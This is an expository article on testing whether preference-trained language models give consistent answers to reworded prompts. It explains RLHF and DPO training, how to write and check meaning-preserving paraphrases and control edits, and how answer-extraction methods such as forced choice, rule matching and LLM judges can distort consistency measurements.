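# Measuring whether preference-trained language models answer equivalent prompts alike

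## What is being measured, and how preference training could affect it

A language model may answer the same question differently depending on how it is worded. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each dilemma ended in one of two yes-or-no questions that differed by a single word: "Do you APPROVE" a course of action, or "Do you OPPOSE" it. A model that answers consistently should say yes to one and no to the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, mostly said "no" to both. On a scale where −1 means "no" to both questions every time, and 0 means that the two questions yield the same verdict on average, it scored −0.91, though Huang notes that this figure rests on fewer usable answers than planned. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning,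 scored −0.08. Models that read images make the same kind of mistake. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) asked questions about colour and material once as "same?" and once as "different?", and the two answers contradicted each other 31.4% of the time.

A consistency test extends this idea to a set of equivalent prompts, called variants, which ask for the same thing, so that a good answer to one is a good answer to all. The model answers every variant, and consistency is the degree to which its answers agree in substance. Sometimes answers must differ in wording to agree, as when one variant asks about approving and another about opposing, so that "yes" to one means "no" to the other. For plain rewordings, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, write the consistency requirement as $f(x) = f(T(x))$, where $x$ is a prompt, $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $T$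 is any rewriting that keeps the meaning.

Developers train most chat models on judgments about which of several answers is better. Only tests can show whether this training makes a model respond to what people want, however they phrase it, but the training methods give some reason to doubt that it does.

### From base model to preference-trained model

Developers first train a neural network on a very large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model continues the text in its input, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

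Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Then the contractors compared answers. For each prompt in a set of about 33,000, a contractor saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. Every ranking breaks up into preference pairs: a preferred answer and a rejected one, both to the same prompt. On these pairs OpenAI fitted a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends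 only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Last came reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote answers to prompts from a third set, of about 31,000, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores. Fitting a reward model to preferences and then training against it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its objective as

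$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\ -\ \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \|\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, assigns to $y$ given $x$. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps some variety in the answers and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the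 reward model is accurate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best possible model under the objective above is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. When this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, $Z(x)$ drops out, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss to minimise directly on preference pairs:

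$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now contains prompts, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The quantity $h_\theta(x,y)$ is positive when training has made answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative when less likely. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of $y_w$, relative to the reference model, by more than that of $y_l$.

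A preference-trained model has been trained with RLHF, DPO or a closely related method, usually after SFT. The preferences can come from people or from another AI model, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

### Each wording has its own term

Both formulas are averages over prompts. In RLHF, prompt $x$ contributes the rewards of the answers to $x$, minus the penalty for departing from the reference model on $x$. In DPO, it contributes comparisons between two answers to $x$. If $x$ and $x'$ are two wordings of one question, each has its own term and no term contains the answers to both, so a model that answers $x$ well and $x'$ badly loses the same amount as if the prompts were unrelated. The training set-up in Ouyang and colleagues matches the RLHF formula. The model receives a random customer prompt and responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

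$Z(x)$ cancels only because of this separation. It can differ between $x$ and $x'$, so it would not cancel in a comparison between an answer to $x$ and an answer to $x'$. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the ideal trained model unchanged. A reward model could therefore score every answer to $x$ ten points above every answer to $x'$, and the gap would not be visible in the preference pairs or the ideal trained model.

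Consistency can still arise indirectly. All prompts share one set of weights, so an update that improves the answer to $x$ will often change the answer to $x'$ too, and varied prompts make the model more likely to learn what different wordings have in common. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from real users, with at most 200 from any one of them. But OpenAI cut duplicates by removing prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, which probably also discarded some close variants of the same request.

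The reward model can also affect consistency. If it ranks answers in the same order and by the same margins under $x$ and $x'$, training pushes the answers to both prompts in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, which should help. But the reward model takes the wording as input, and it starts as a copy of the SFT model, with any sensitivity to phrasing that model has. The labels are also noisy, since two contractors agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons. When different people judge two wordings, they may prefer opposite answers, and a model that fits both labels will be inconsistent. Many labels per question would average this out, but the procedure does not guarantee that many. Even if the reward did not depend on wording, training would only reweight the reference model's probabilities, which may already differ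 between the two prompts.

Some researchers do train models to answer different wordings of a question consistently. The method in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model partly for agreeing with its own answers to other paraphrases of the question. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, used supervised fine-tuning. Each training example included the original question, a paraphrase, and an instruction to check that the same option fits both. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small tuned model from Meta, the average standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings fell from about 0.22 to 0.16 on general-knowledge questions. On mathematics it fell from about 0.26 to 0.20, but accuracy also dropped, from 73.8% to 68.5%.

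The gain is probably smaller than it looks. Choi had picked the test questions because this model answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model might have made it look more consistent on them. Two other models in the experiment improved less on general knowledge, and one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, became slightly less consistent on mathematics while its accuracy rose. Standard RLHF and DPO include no such link.

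### What consistency leaves out

A model can easily learn to answer paraphrases alike without answering them correctly. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was first trained only to match its answers across paraphrases of questions about medical images. It learned to say "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers had to add a second loss term for correct answers to prevent this.

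A model can thus be consistently wrong. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) found no correlation between accuracy and consistency on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Among Meta's OPT base models, the version with 2.7 billion parameters was more consistent than the one with 125 million (37.6 against 27.7 on a score of matching answers) but less accurate. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model is inconsistent. Faghih and colleagues compared the answers of Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to the original TruthfulQA questions with its most common result across paraphrases. Accuracy was 16.9% both ways, but the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed on 23% of the questions.

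Consistency is also different from determinism, which means returning the same output every time the identical prompt is given. When Faghih and colleagues removed all randomness from how models generated answers, more than 40% of the paraphrase sets still contained conflicting grades for some models. Conversely, a model that picks its words partly at random can be consistent if equivalent prompts produce the same mix of answers.

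The medical model that always answered "Yes" did so even when a change to the question should have changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly answered "no" whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". Its answers would look stable to anyone who counted only the word "no", but the change of verb should have reversed them. A good test therefore includes some pairs of prompts whose answers should differ.

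For some purposes, a single fixed answer is the wrong goal. Faghih and colleagues accept variation in summaries and creative writing. The problem is clearer in opinion surveys. The main system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) in *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) asks the model to reply as a randomly selected adult. If the public is divided, a model that always says "yes" simulates it badly. The share of "yes" answers should stay the same across wordings, though perhaps even the share should vary, since wording affects human respondents too. Preference training usually doesn't aim to match the public's mix of answers. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to know about it, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

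### What separates a released "instruct" model from its base

Developers often release tuned models under names that include "instruct" or "chat", which do not indicate how the models were trained. Some tuned models, like Google's Flan-T5, have had only SFT, and others have had SFT followed by DPO. InstructGPT had SFT and RLHF, and training for its main version also mixed in more text prediction to limit declines in performance on other tasks.

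More recent training recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a rule supplies the reward instead of a model of human preferences. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, describes two examples from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no SFT before reinforcement learning, and its rewards came from rules that checked the accuracy and format of its answers. R1-Zero is therefore not a preference-trained model in the sense used here, despite its extensive reinforcement learning.

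A comparison between a base model and its instruct version therefore does not necessarily isolate the effect of preference training. The instruct version may have learned from SFT what an answer should look like, or from checkable tasks how to reason before answering, and either could change its consistency. In answer quality, a better prompt alone closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to follow. Ouyang and colleagues could also separate the effects of the later training steps, because they had kept the SFT model and could compare it with the RLHF model trained from it.

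Comparisons between unrelated models are even harder to interpret. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared OPT base models with Flan-T5 XL and two models they class as RLHF-trained, StableVicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B. On agreement across paraphrases, the two RLHF models scored 38.5 and 20.7, one above and one below the largest OPT model's 24.4. These models differ in size, training text and tuning, so the scores are not enough to determine which of those differences mattered.

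## Writing prompt variants that keep the meaning

A variant that slightly changes what a prompt asks can make a consistent model look inconsistent, because answering a different question differently is not a mistake. In *InfiniteScienceGym*, Bentham and Srikumar (2026) had three language models reword the same 500 questions about scientific data files, then checked 50 rewordings from each model by hand.

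| Who worded the questions | Rewordings with the same meaning | Accuracy of GPT-5.4 | Accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | – | 49.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 48.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 78% | 43.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 39.1% | 27.8% |

Claude loses 16 points on Gemma's rewordings, which makes it seem very sensitive to phrasing, but it loses about 2 on GPT-OSS's. Some rewordings also change the meaning of the question. One original question concerned oscillations that died out within 269.3 seconds, while Qwen's version asked about oscillations that had not, so a model that read the new question carefully would be marked wrong.

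### Choosing the questions and what may change

Some questions are hard to reword without changing their meaning. For the RoParQ benchmark, Choi started with about 142,000 multiple-choice questions and removed those that came with a passage, had a blank to fill in, or ran to more than three sentences. Choi also removed questions under ten words, because a small edit to a short question easily changes its meaning. These and similar filters left 31,610 questions. People often type short questions, though, and the benchmark doesn't measure how models handle them.

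The next decision is which features of the prompt may vary. Faghih and colleagues gave their paraphrasing model one cue at a time. Some cues were structural, such as reordering clauses or substituting synonyms, and others specified a formal, casual or polite tone. Using one cue per variant lets researchers see which kind of change affected the answers. Reordered answer options and changed layouts are also variants, but they need separate tests.

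Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used a wider scheme. For each of 12,000 instructions, including coding, mathematics and creative writing tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two variants under each of five strategies:

- *Semantic restructuring* rewrites the sentences extensively but keeps the task.
- *Irrelevant context* surrounds the task with unrelated material, such as historical facts or fiction.
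- *Style shifting* turns the instruction into, say, a legal contract or a casual chat.
- *Vagueness* adds words like "roughly" and conditions like "if applicable".
- *Structural noise* adds typos, stray punctuation and irregular spacing.

Xie and colleagues call all five variants semantically equivalent, but they write in their rewriting prompt that vagueness should make the task appear "less strict and more open-ended". That can change the request. For example, a 230-word answer satisfies "write roughly 200 words" but not "write exactly 200 words".

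A similarity score would not catch the problem. Xie and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and measured how far each variant was from its original. The vague variants were closest, at about 0.07 on average. The noisy ones were farthest, at about 0.36, although a typo usually leaves the task intact.

### Accepting or rejecting a rewording

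Variants can come from a person, a program or a language model. Writing by hand gives the most control but is slow. A program can insert typos or swap nouns consistently, but it cannot rephrase freely. Language models can rephrase freely and cheaply, so they write most large test sets, usually under restrictions. For example, the paraphrasing prompt in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rules out negations. Choi also gave the paraphrasing models the correct answer to keep the rewording accurate, though this could add a hint to the question.

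In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had two models write nine variants of each of 11,469 trivia questions. One original question was "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?", and its answer is Khartoum. The third rewording below comes from their dataset, and the others are illustrations.

| Rewording | Verdict | Reason |
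|---|---|---|
| In what city does the Blue Nile join the White Nile? | Accept | The words and structure change, but the request does not. |
| at wich city do the blue and white niles meet | Accept, as a typo variant | The errors leave no doubt about the question. |
| At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet? | Reject | "In central Sudan" is now a fair answer. |
| In which African capital do the Blue and White Niles meet? | Reject | The answer is the same, but the question contains a new clue. |
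| Name the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, in Arabic script. | Reject | An added constraint rules out answers that were good before. |

Razavi and colleagues present the "geographical location" variant as an example of a model failing after a slight change of wording, but the failure is partly due to the variant itself.

Some shifts in meaning are harder to notice. "Should the city allow street music at night?" differs subtly from "Should the city not forbid street music at night?" because "allow" can suggest active permission, such as a licence, while "not forbid" only means leaving the musicians alone. Someone who wants the city to stay out of the matter could say no to the first and yes to the second. The negation also makes a bare "no" hard to interpret, so this pair should not count as a plain paraphrase. Similarly, the "approve" and "oppose" questions in Huang's moral dilemmas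 are not exact opposites, because an undecided person can honestly say no to both.

A checklist helps reviewers find such shifts. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers had to reject a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, altered a number, name or relevant tense, changed the modality ("may" to "must"), reversed a comparison, or swapped subject and object. Other changes are acceptable only in some contexts. Wahle notes in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025) that "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" can serve the same purpose, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may still like dogs. Reviewers therefore need to see the whole prompt, not just the words that changed.

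### Checking equivalence at scale

For questions with an answer key, the easiest check is whether the correct answer stays the same. This catches a reversed condition or a changed number, but it misses three of the faults in the table above, because Khartoum is still a correct answer to all the rejected questions.

Authors who review their own variants can catch finer faults because they know what each question is for. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), authors checked 20 paraphrases in each language. For the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", a paraphrase changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both reviewers objected that the question called for two terms. But authors can review only a limited number of pairs, and they may read their intended meaning into a sentence that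 does not express it.

Faghih and colleagues automated most of the work. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each paraphrase and its original could be used interchangeably. A second model tested whether each version entailed the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be. But GPT-4.1-mini may miss changes in meaning that it introduced itself, and entailment fits statements better than questions, which are neither true nor false.

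Five annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs, and their verdicts matched the pipeline's in 92.4% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives a similar range for 1,072 pairs. The two papers report the same number of pairs for each of the three datasets they share, and identical agreement on two of them, so they probably use the same annotations. The figures don't measure how often two annotators would agree with each other.

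Many sets of paraphrases could contain a faulty one even at the 92.4% agreement found for the mathematics dataset GSM8K, where each question had 8.44 paraphrases on average. If every disagreement reflected a faulty paraphrase, and these were spread randomly across questions, about half the questions would have at least one ($1 - 0.924^{8.44} \approx 0.49$). Not every faulty paraphrase changes the answer, but a measure that calls a question inconsistent whenever any two answers differ could badly overstate inconsistency.

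Faghih and colleagues tested this by adding a second judge that also had to approve each paraphrase. The average number of paraphrases per question fell to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini. They recalculated how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across paraphrases. With GPT-5 as the second judge, this rate hardly changed for weaker models (from 10.6% to 9.5% for Llama-3.1 8B), but it fell by about half for GPT-4.1-mini, from 2.7% to 1.4%. The overall pattern holds under stricter filtering, as Faghih and colleagues conclude, but faulty paraphrases may account for much of the small inconsistency measured in strong models.

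Prompt variants can be heavily reworded and still pass a strict check for equivalent meaning. In *SPENCE* (2026), a test of models that turn questions into database queries, people judged more than 85% of 300 paraphrases equivalent to the originals. The share was about the same whether a paraphrase's sentence structure was similar to the original's or very different.

### Questions without an answer key

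An opinion question has no answer key, so annotators have to agree that both wordings mean the same thing. They can consider how a supporter, an opponent, and someone who is undecided or rejects the choice would answer. The pair passes if each person would answer both wordings the same way, after reversing yes and no where necessary. "Allow" and "not forbid" pass for the supporter and the opponent but fail for the person who wants no policy at all. The annotators should disagree about the issue, since people may not notice a loaded word that favours their own side.

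Another approach is to agree on a fact that bears on the choice, without declaring any choice correct. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote scenes in which one can attend first either to a person or animal at little risk, or to an object about to be damaged. In one, a healthy cat jumps from a table onto thick carpet just as a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. Five reviewers who had not seen any model's answers judged each scene. A scene was kept only if at least four agreed that the object faced the greater immediate damage, that everyday knowledge was enough to see this, that no missing detail would change the comparison, and that both actions were natural. Testers can then check whether a model's choices follow the physical risk.

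### Edits that should change the answer

Control edits are small changes that should change the answer, so they expose a model that ignores its input. Changing "city" to "country" in the Nile question, for example, should change the answer from Khartoum to Sudan. The reviewers' checklist of forbidden changes is a good source of controls, because dropping a "not", changing a number or swapping two roles often changes the answer. Controls should alter about as much text as the paraphrases do, since otherwise a model could pass by reacting to the amount of change.

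Li and colleagues used two kinds of control prompt. The "Neutral" version replaces the cat with a rubber ball, and the cup remains the more fragile object. In "Reverse", the cat falls from a high balcony towards stone while the cup drops into a padded box, so the cat faces the greater harm. GPT-5.6 Sol put the low-risk person or animal first in 31% of its answers to the main scenes, but in both controls it chose the side at greater risk every time. The model can therefore probably compare physical risks, and it probably doesn't always pick living things. Each control had only ten prompts, so the results are weak evidence about any particular scene.

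### How a test set can bias the result

Paraphrases written by a language model may be clearer than the originals, which could make the task easier and hide sensitivity to messier wording. Wahle used models trained on types of paraphrase to reword instructions, and scores rose by about 6% in title generation, text completion and summarization. Xie and colleagues had a model add technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. On coding tasks, the average quality score rose from 77 to 83, and its standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7. Both systems were meant to improve prompts, and ordinary paraphrasing may not have this effect. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on GSM8K paraphrases, and every model's average accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower than on the original wording. If several writers, including people, paraphrase the prompts, reporting results for each writer would show whether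 one writer's style is causing the change in scores.

The way questions are selected can distort the measurement more. To build RoParQ, Choi had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer three wordings of every question, each with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if one or two of its wordings were "perfectly correct", meaning that all eight answers were right. That left 10,274 of the 31,610 questions, or 33%. Some may have qualified because of option order rather than wording, since one wrong answer in eight made a wording fail.

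The rule also selects faulty paraphrases, because a model's answers are likely to differ when the question's meaning has changed. Choi reports no human check of equivalence. If 5% of the original sets had contained a faulty paraphrase and the model had answered all of these inconsistently, they would form about 15% of the final benchmark. The rule also makes comparisons between models less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came last of ten models on Choi's consistency score, behind even the less accurate Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the questions had been chosen because Llama answered them inconsistently. RoParQ can still serve as a collection of hard cases, but its scores do not estimate how often models are inconsistent on ordinary questions.

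Li and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their scenes before testing and never using model responses to select them. The same rule should apply to individual variants. Removing a paraphrase only after it produces a strange answer biases the result in the other direction. Anyone who finds a faulty paraphrase after testing should check the whole set for the same fault and report the results with and without the faulty paraphrases.

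Even carefully checked paraphrases may not resemble what users write. Faghih and colleagues argue that their paraphrases give a lower bound on real inconsistency because users vary their phrasing more. This is plausible, but it holds only if faulty paraphrases have not inflated the measured inconsistency. Eight polished rewrites from one model also provide little evidence about how models handle fragments, dialect or questions from people still learning the language. A better sample would come from user logs, or from asking many people to each write a question about the same situation.

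## Getting the answers out of the model and scoring them

Once a model has responded to every variant, testers have to decide what answer each response contains. They do this in three main ways, and their choice can determine whether the model looks consistent.

In forced choice, the model reads a question with lettered options, and the tester compares the probabilities it gives to the letters as the next token:

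$$\hat{a}(x)=\arg\max_{a\in\{A,B,C,D\}}P(a\mid x)$$

The most probable letter counts as the answer $\hat{a}(x)$ to prompt $x$, even if the model was far more likely to begin with another word. This method takes little compute, and it works on base models, which may not follow an instruction to choose. But it needs access to the probabilities, and *MORABLES* (2025) lists Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and two reasoning models among those that did not provide them.

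In the other two methods, the model writes a response, and either a program searches it for set patterns or a second language model, called an LLM judge, reads it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) combines them. A program tries five patterns in order, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. GPT-4o-mini then reads the same response, and if it returns an answer, that answer replaces the program's.

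### One model, three results

Suppose a tuned model gets the Nile question with four options: A. Cairo, B. Khartoum, C. Addis Ababa, D. Juba. The rule looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. The responses here are invented.

| Variant | What the model writes | Forced choice | Rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet? | "The answer is B." | B | B | Khartoum |
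| In what city does the Blue Nile join the White Nile? | "They meet at Khartoum, in Sudan." | B | No match | Khartoum |
| at wich city do the blue and white niles meet | "A single city fits: Khartoum." | A | No match | Khartoum |

The model gives the same answer all three times, but only the judge records it as the same. The rule fails twice because the model names the city instead of the letter. Forced choice records a switch to Cairo because the model is about to write the English word "A", which is also the letter for Cairo.

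A judge can also hide changes in the model's answers. If the model wrote "Cairo" for one variant and "Juba" for another, a judge that only marks answers right or wrong would mark both wrong, and the model would look consistent. For a consistency test, the judge should therefore report which answer the model gave. The tester can compare that answer with the answer key separately.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring

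Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven tuned models: four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The others asked for written answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and short facts (SimpleQA). For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, which kept the questions the same but varied the instructions and, on the multiple-choice tests, the option labels and the requested answer format.

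They then compared "heuristic" scoring with an LLM judge. On the multiple-choice tests, the heuristic was forced choice, which they could apply only to the four open models. On NarrativeQA, it counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer. On MATH, a program extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. They gave the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and it classified the response as matching the correct answer or not.

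On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under forced choice, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because twelve values with that standard deviation can span at most about 0.025. The ranking of models also varied less across templates under the judge. The figures below are average rank correlations between pairs of templates, where 1 means both templates rank the models in the same order.

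| Benchmark | Heuristic scoring | LLM judge, same models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

SimpleQA had no heuristic score, and its correlation under the judge was 0.81. On GPQA, the correlation under the judge was 0.50 for the four similar models, whose order still depended heavily on the template. It rose to 0.90 with all seven models, probably because the added models differ more in ability and are easier to rank.

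The templates help explain why forced choice did so badly. Forced choice measures how probable each option is as the immediate continuation of the prompt, but five of the twelve multiple-choice templates include instructions to begin with other words, such as "The answer is". Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25. Careful rules can avoid the problem, as the MATH scores show. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018, so the pattern isn't limited to newer models.

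They also checked the judge against people. Three students marked 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but less closely on NarrativeQA, at 0.67.

The same check undermines the broader conclusion that models are robust to prompt templates. Only 73% of the questions had answers whose correctness was the same under all 12 templates. The share was 88% on SimpleQA but 52% on GPQA. On ARC-Challenge, the students marked answers from Gemma-2, whose average accuracy had barely moved, and found that correctness changed on 7 of the 50 questions. Accuracy can stay steady despite such changes because gains and losses can cancel, as they did for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA.

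Even 73% may overstate consistency, because a model that gives a different wrong answer each time counts as unchanged. It may also understate consistency, because twelve templates give the result for each question many chances to change, and a few changes may be marking errors. The results show that forced choice can greatly exaggerate swings in accuracy, but not that a user who rewords a request will get the same answer.

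### When the first token is not the answer

Forced choice assumes that the model will name an option at once. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C* by comparing the most probable option letter with the option the model went on to write, using 414 opinion-survey questions and six tuned models. The two differed in up to 66% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and in 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A stricter instruction to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not remove it. When the prompt gave "C" as a sample answer, forced choice picked C about 85% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

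A mismatch between a model's first-token and written answers matters for consistency because the two can react differently to the same change in a prompt. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added typos and other small errors to questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and measured the spread of the answers by their entropy, which is zero when the answer never changes. For Gemma-7B, whose first-token and written answers differed 57% of the time, entropy under typos was 0.60 for first-token answers and 0.40 for written ones. For Mistral-7B, with a 10% mismatch, the figures were 0.32 and 0.34. First-token answers thus made a model look more sensitive mainly when they often differed from its written answers.

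Some later models have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often the most probable first token, out of all possible tokens, was a valid option letter. On MMLU, this happened 86% of the time for Qwen-2-7B, but only 9.5% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% for Phi-4. In the other cases, forced choice ranked the option letters even though the most probable first token was something else.

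Their remedy, called prefilling, is to start the model's response with words like "my answer is:" and read the next token. This raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%. Adding only "Please answer only with" and the list of options raised it to 70.2%. Prefilling doesn't always work. Even with it, Phi-4's most probable token was a valid letter only 41% of the time. Prefilling began as a way to get past a model's refusals, so it can also hide cases where one wording leads to a refusal and another does not.

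In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense found that attaching the space after "Answer:" to the colon rather than to the answer letter can change accuracy by up to 11% and alter the models' ranking. A tester should treat the space the same way in every prompt variant.

First-token probabilities may also mean different things in a base model and its tuned version. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on mathematics problems. Forcing it to start with its 20th most likely token hardly changed its accuracy, but doing the same to the base model lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%. This evidence is indirect, because the tokens began worked solutions and were not option letters. However, in an August 2026 study of SFT, the scoring method did change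 the conclusion of a comparison of this kind.

### When rewording changes the form of the answer

Reading the written text avoids the first-token problem, but a new wording can change how a model presents its answer. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and gave them to five small models. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the variants often led to conversational prose, even when the models chose their words without randomness. Only about 22% of the responses to such variants contained the correct label as a whole word. Exact matching would score the rest as failures, even if they expressed the correct answer in other words.

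Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as falling outside the set of allowed answers, but that figure probably includes some ordinary errors, in which the model gave an allowed but incorrect label. If some variants didn't repeat the format instruction, prose was a reasonable reply to them, since they no longer asked for one word.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight tuned models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and respond in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Every variant of the prompt kept the format requirements. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced readable JSON 95% of the time with the original prompt, but 15% with one paraphrase. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 99% to 31%. When a looser rule extracted the category from the text, these two models' choices still often agreed in more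 than 90% of cases. A limit of 150 tokens may have cut off some responses before the JSON was complete, but Mistral-7B-Instruct stayed at 96% or above under the same limit.

Whether such a change counts as inconsistency depends on the use. Someone reading the category would not mind, but a program expecting JSON would stop working. A test should therefore record the answer and its format separately.

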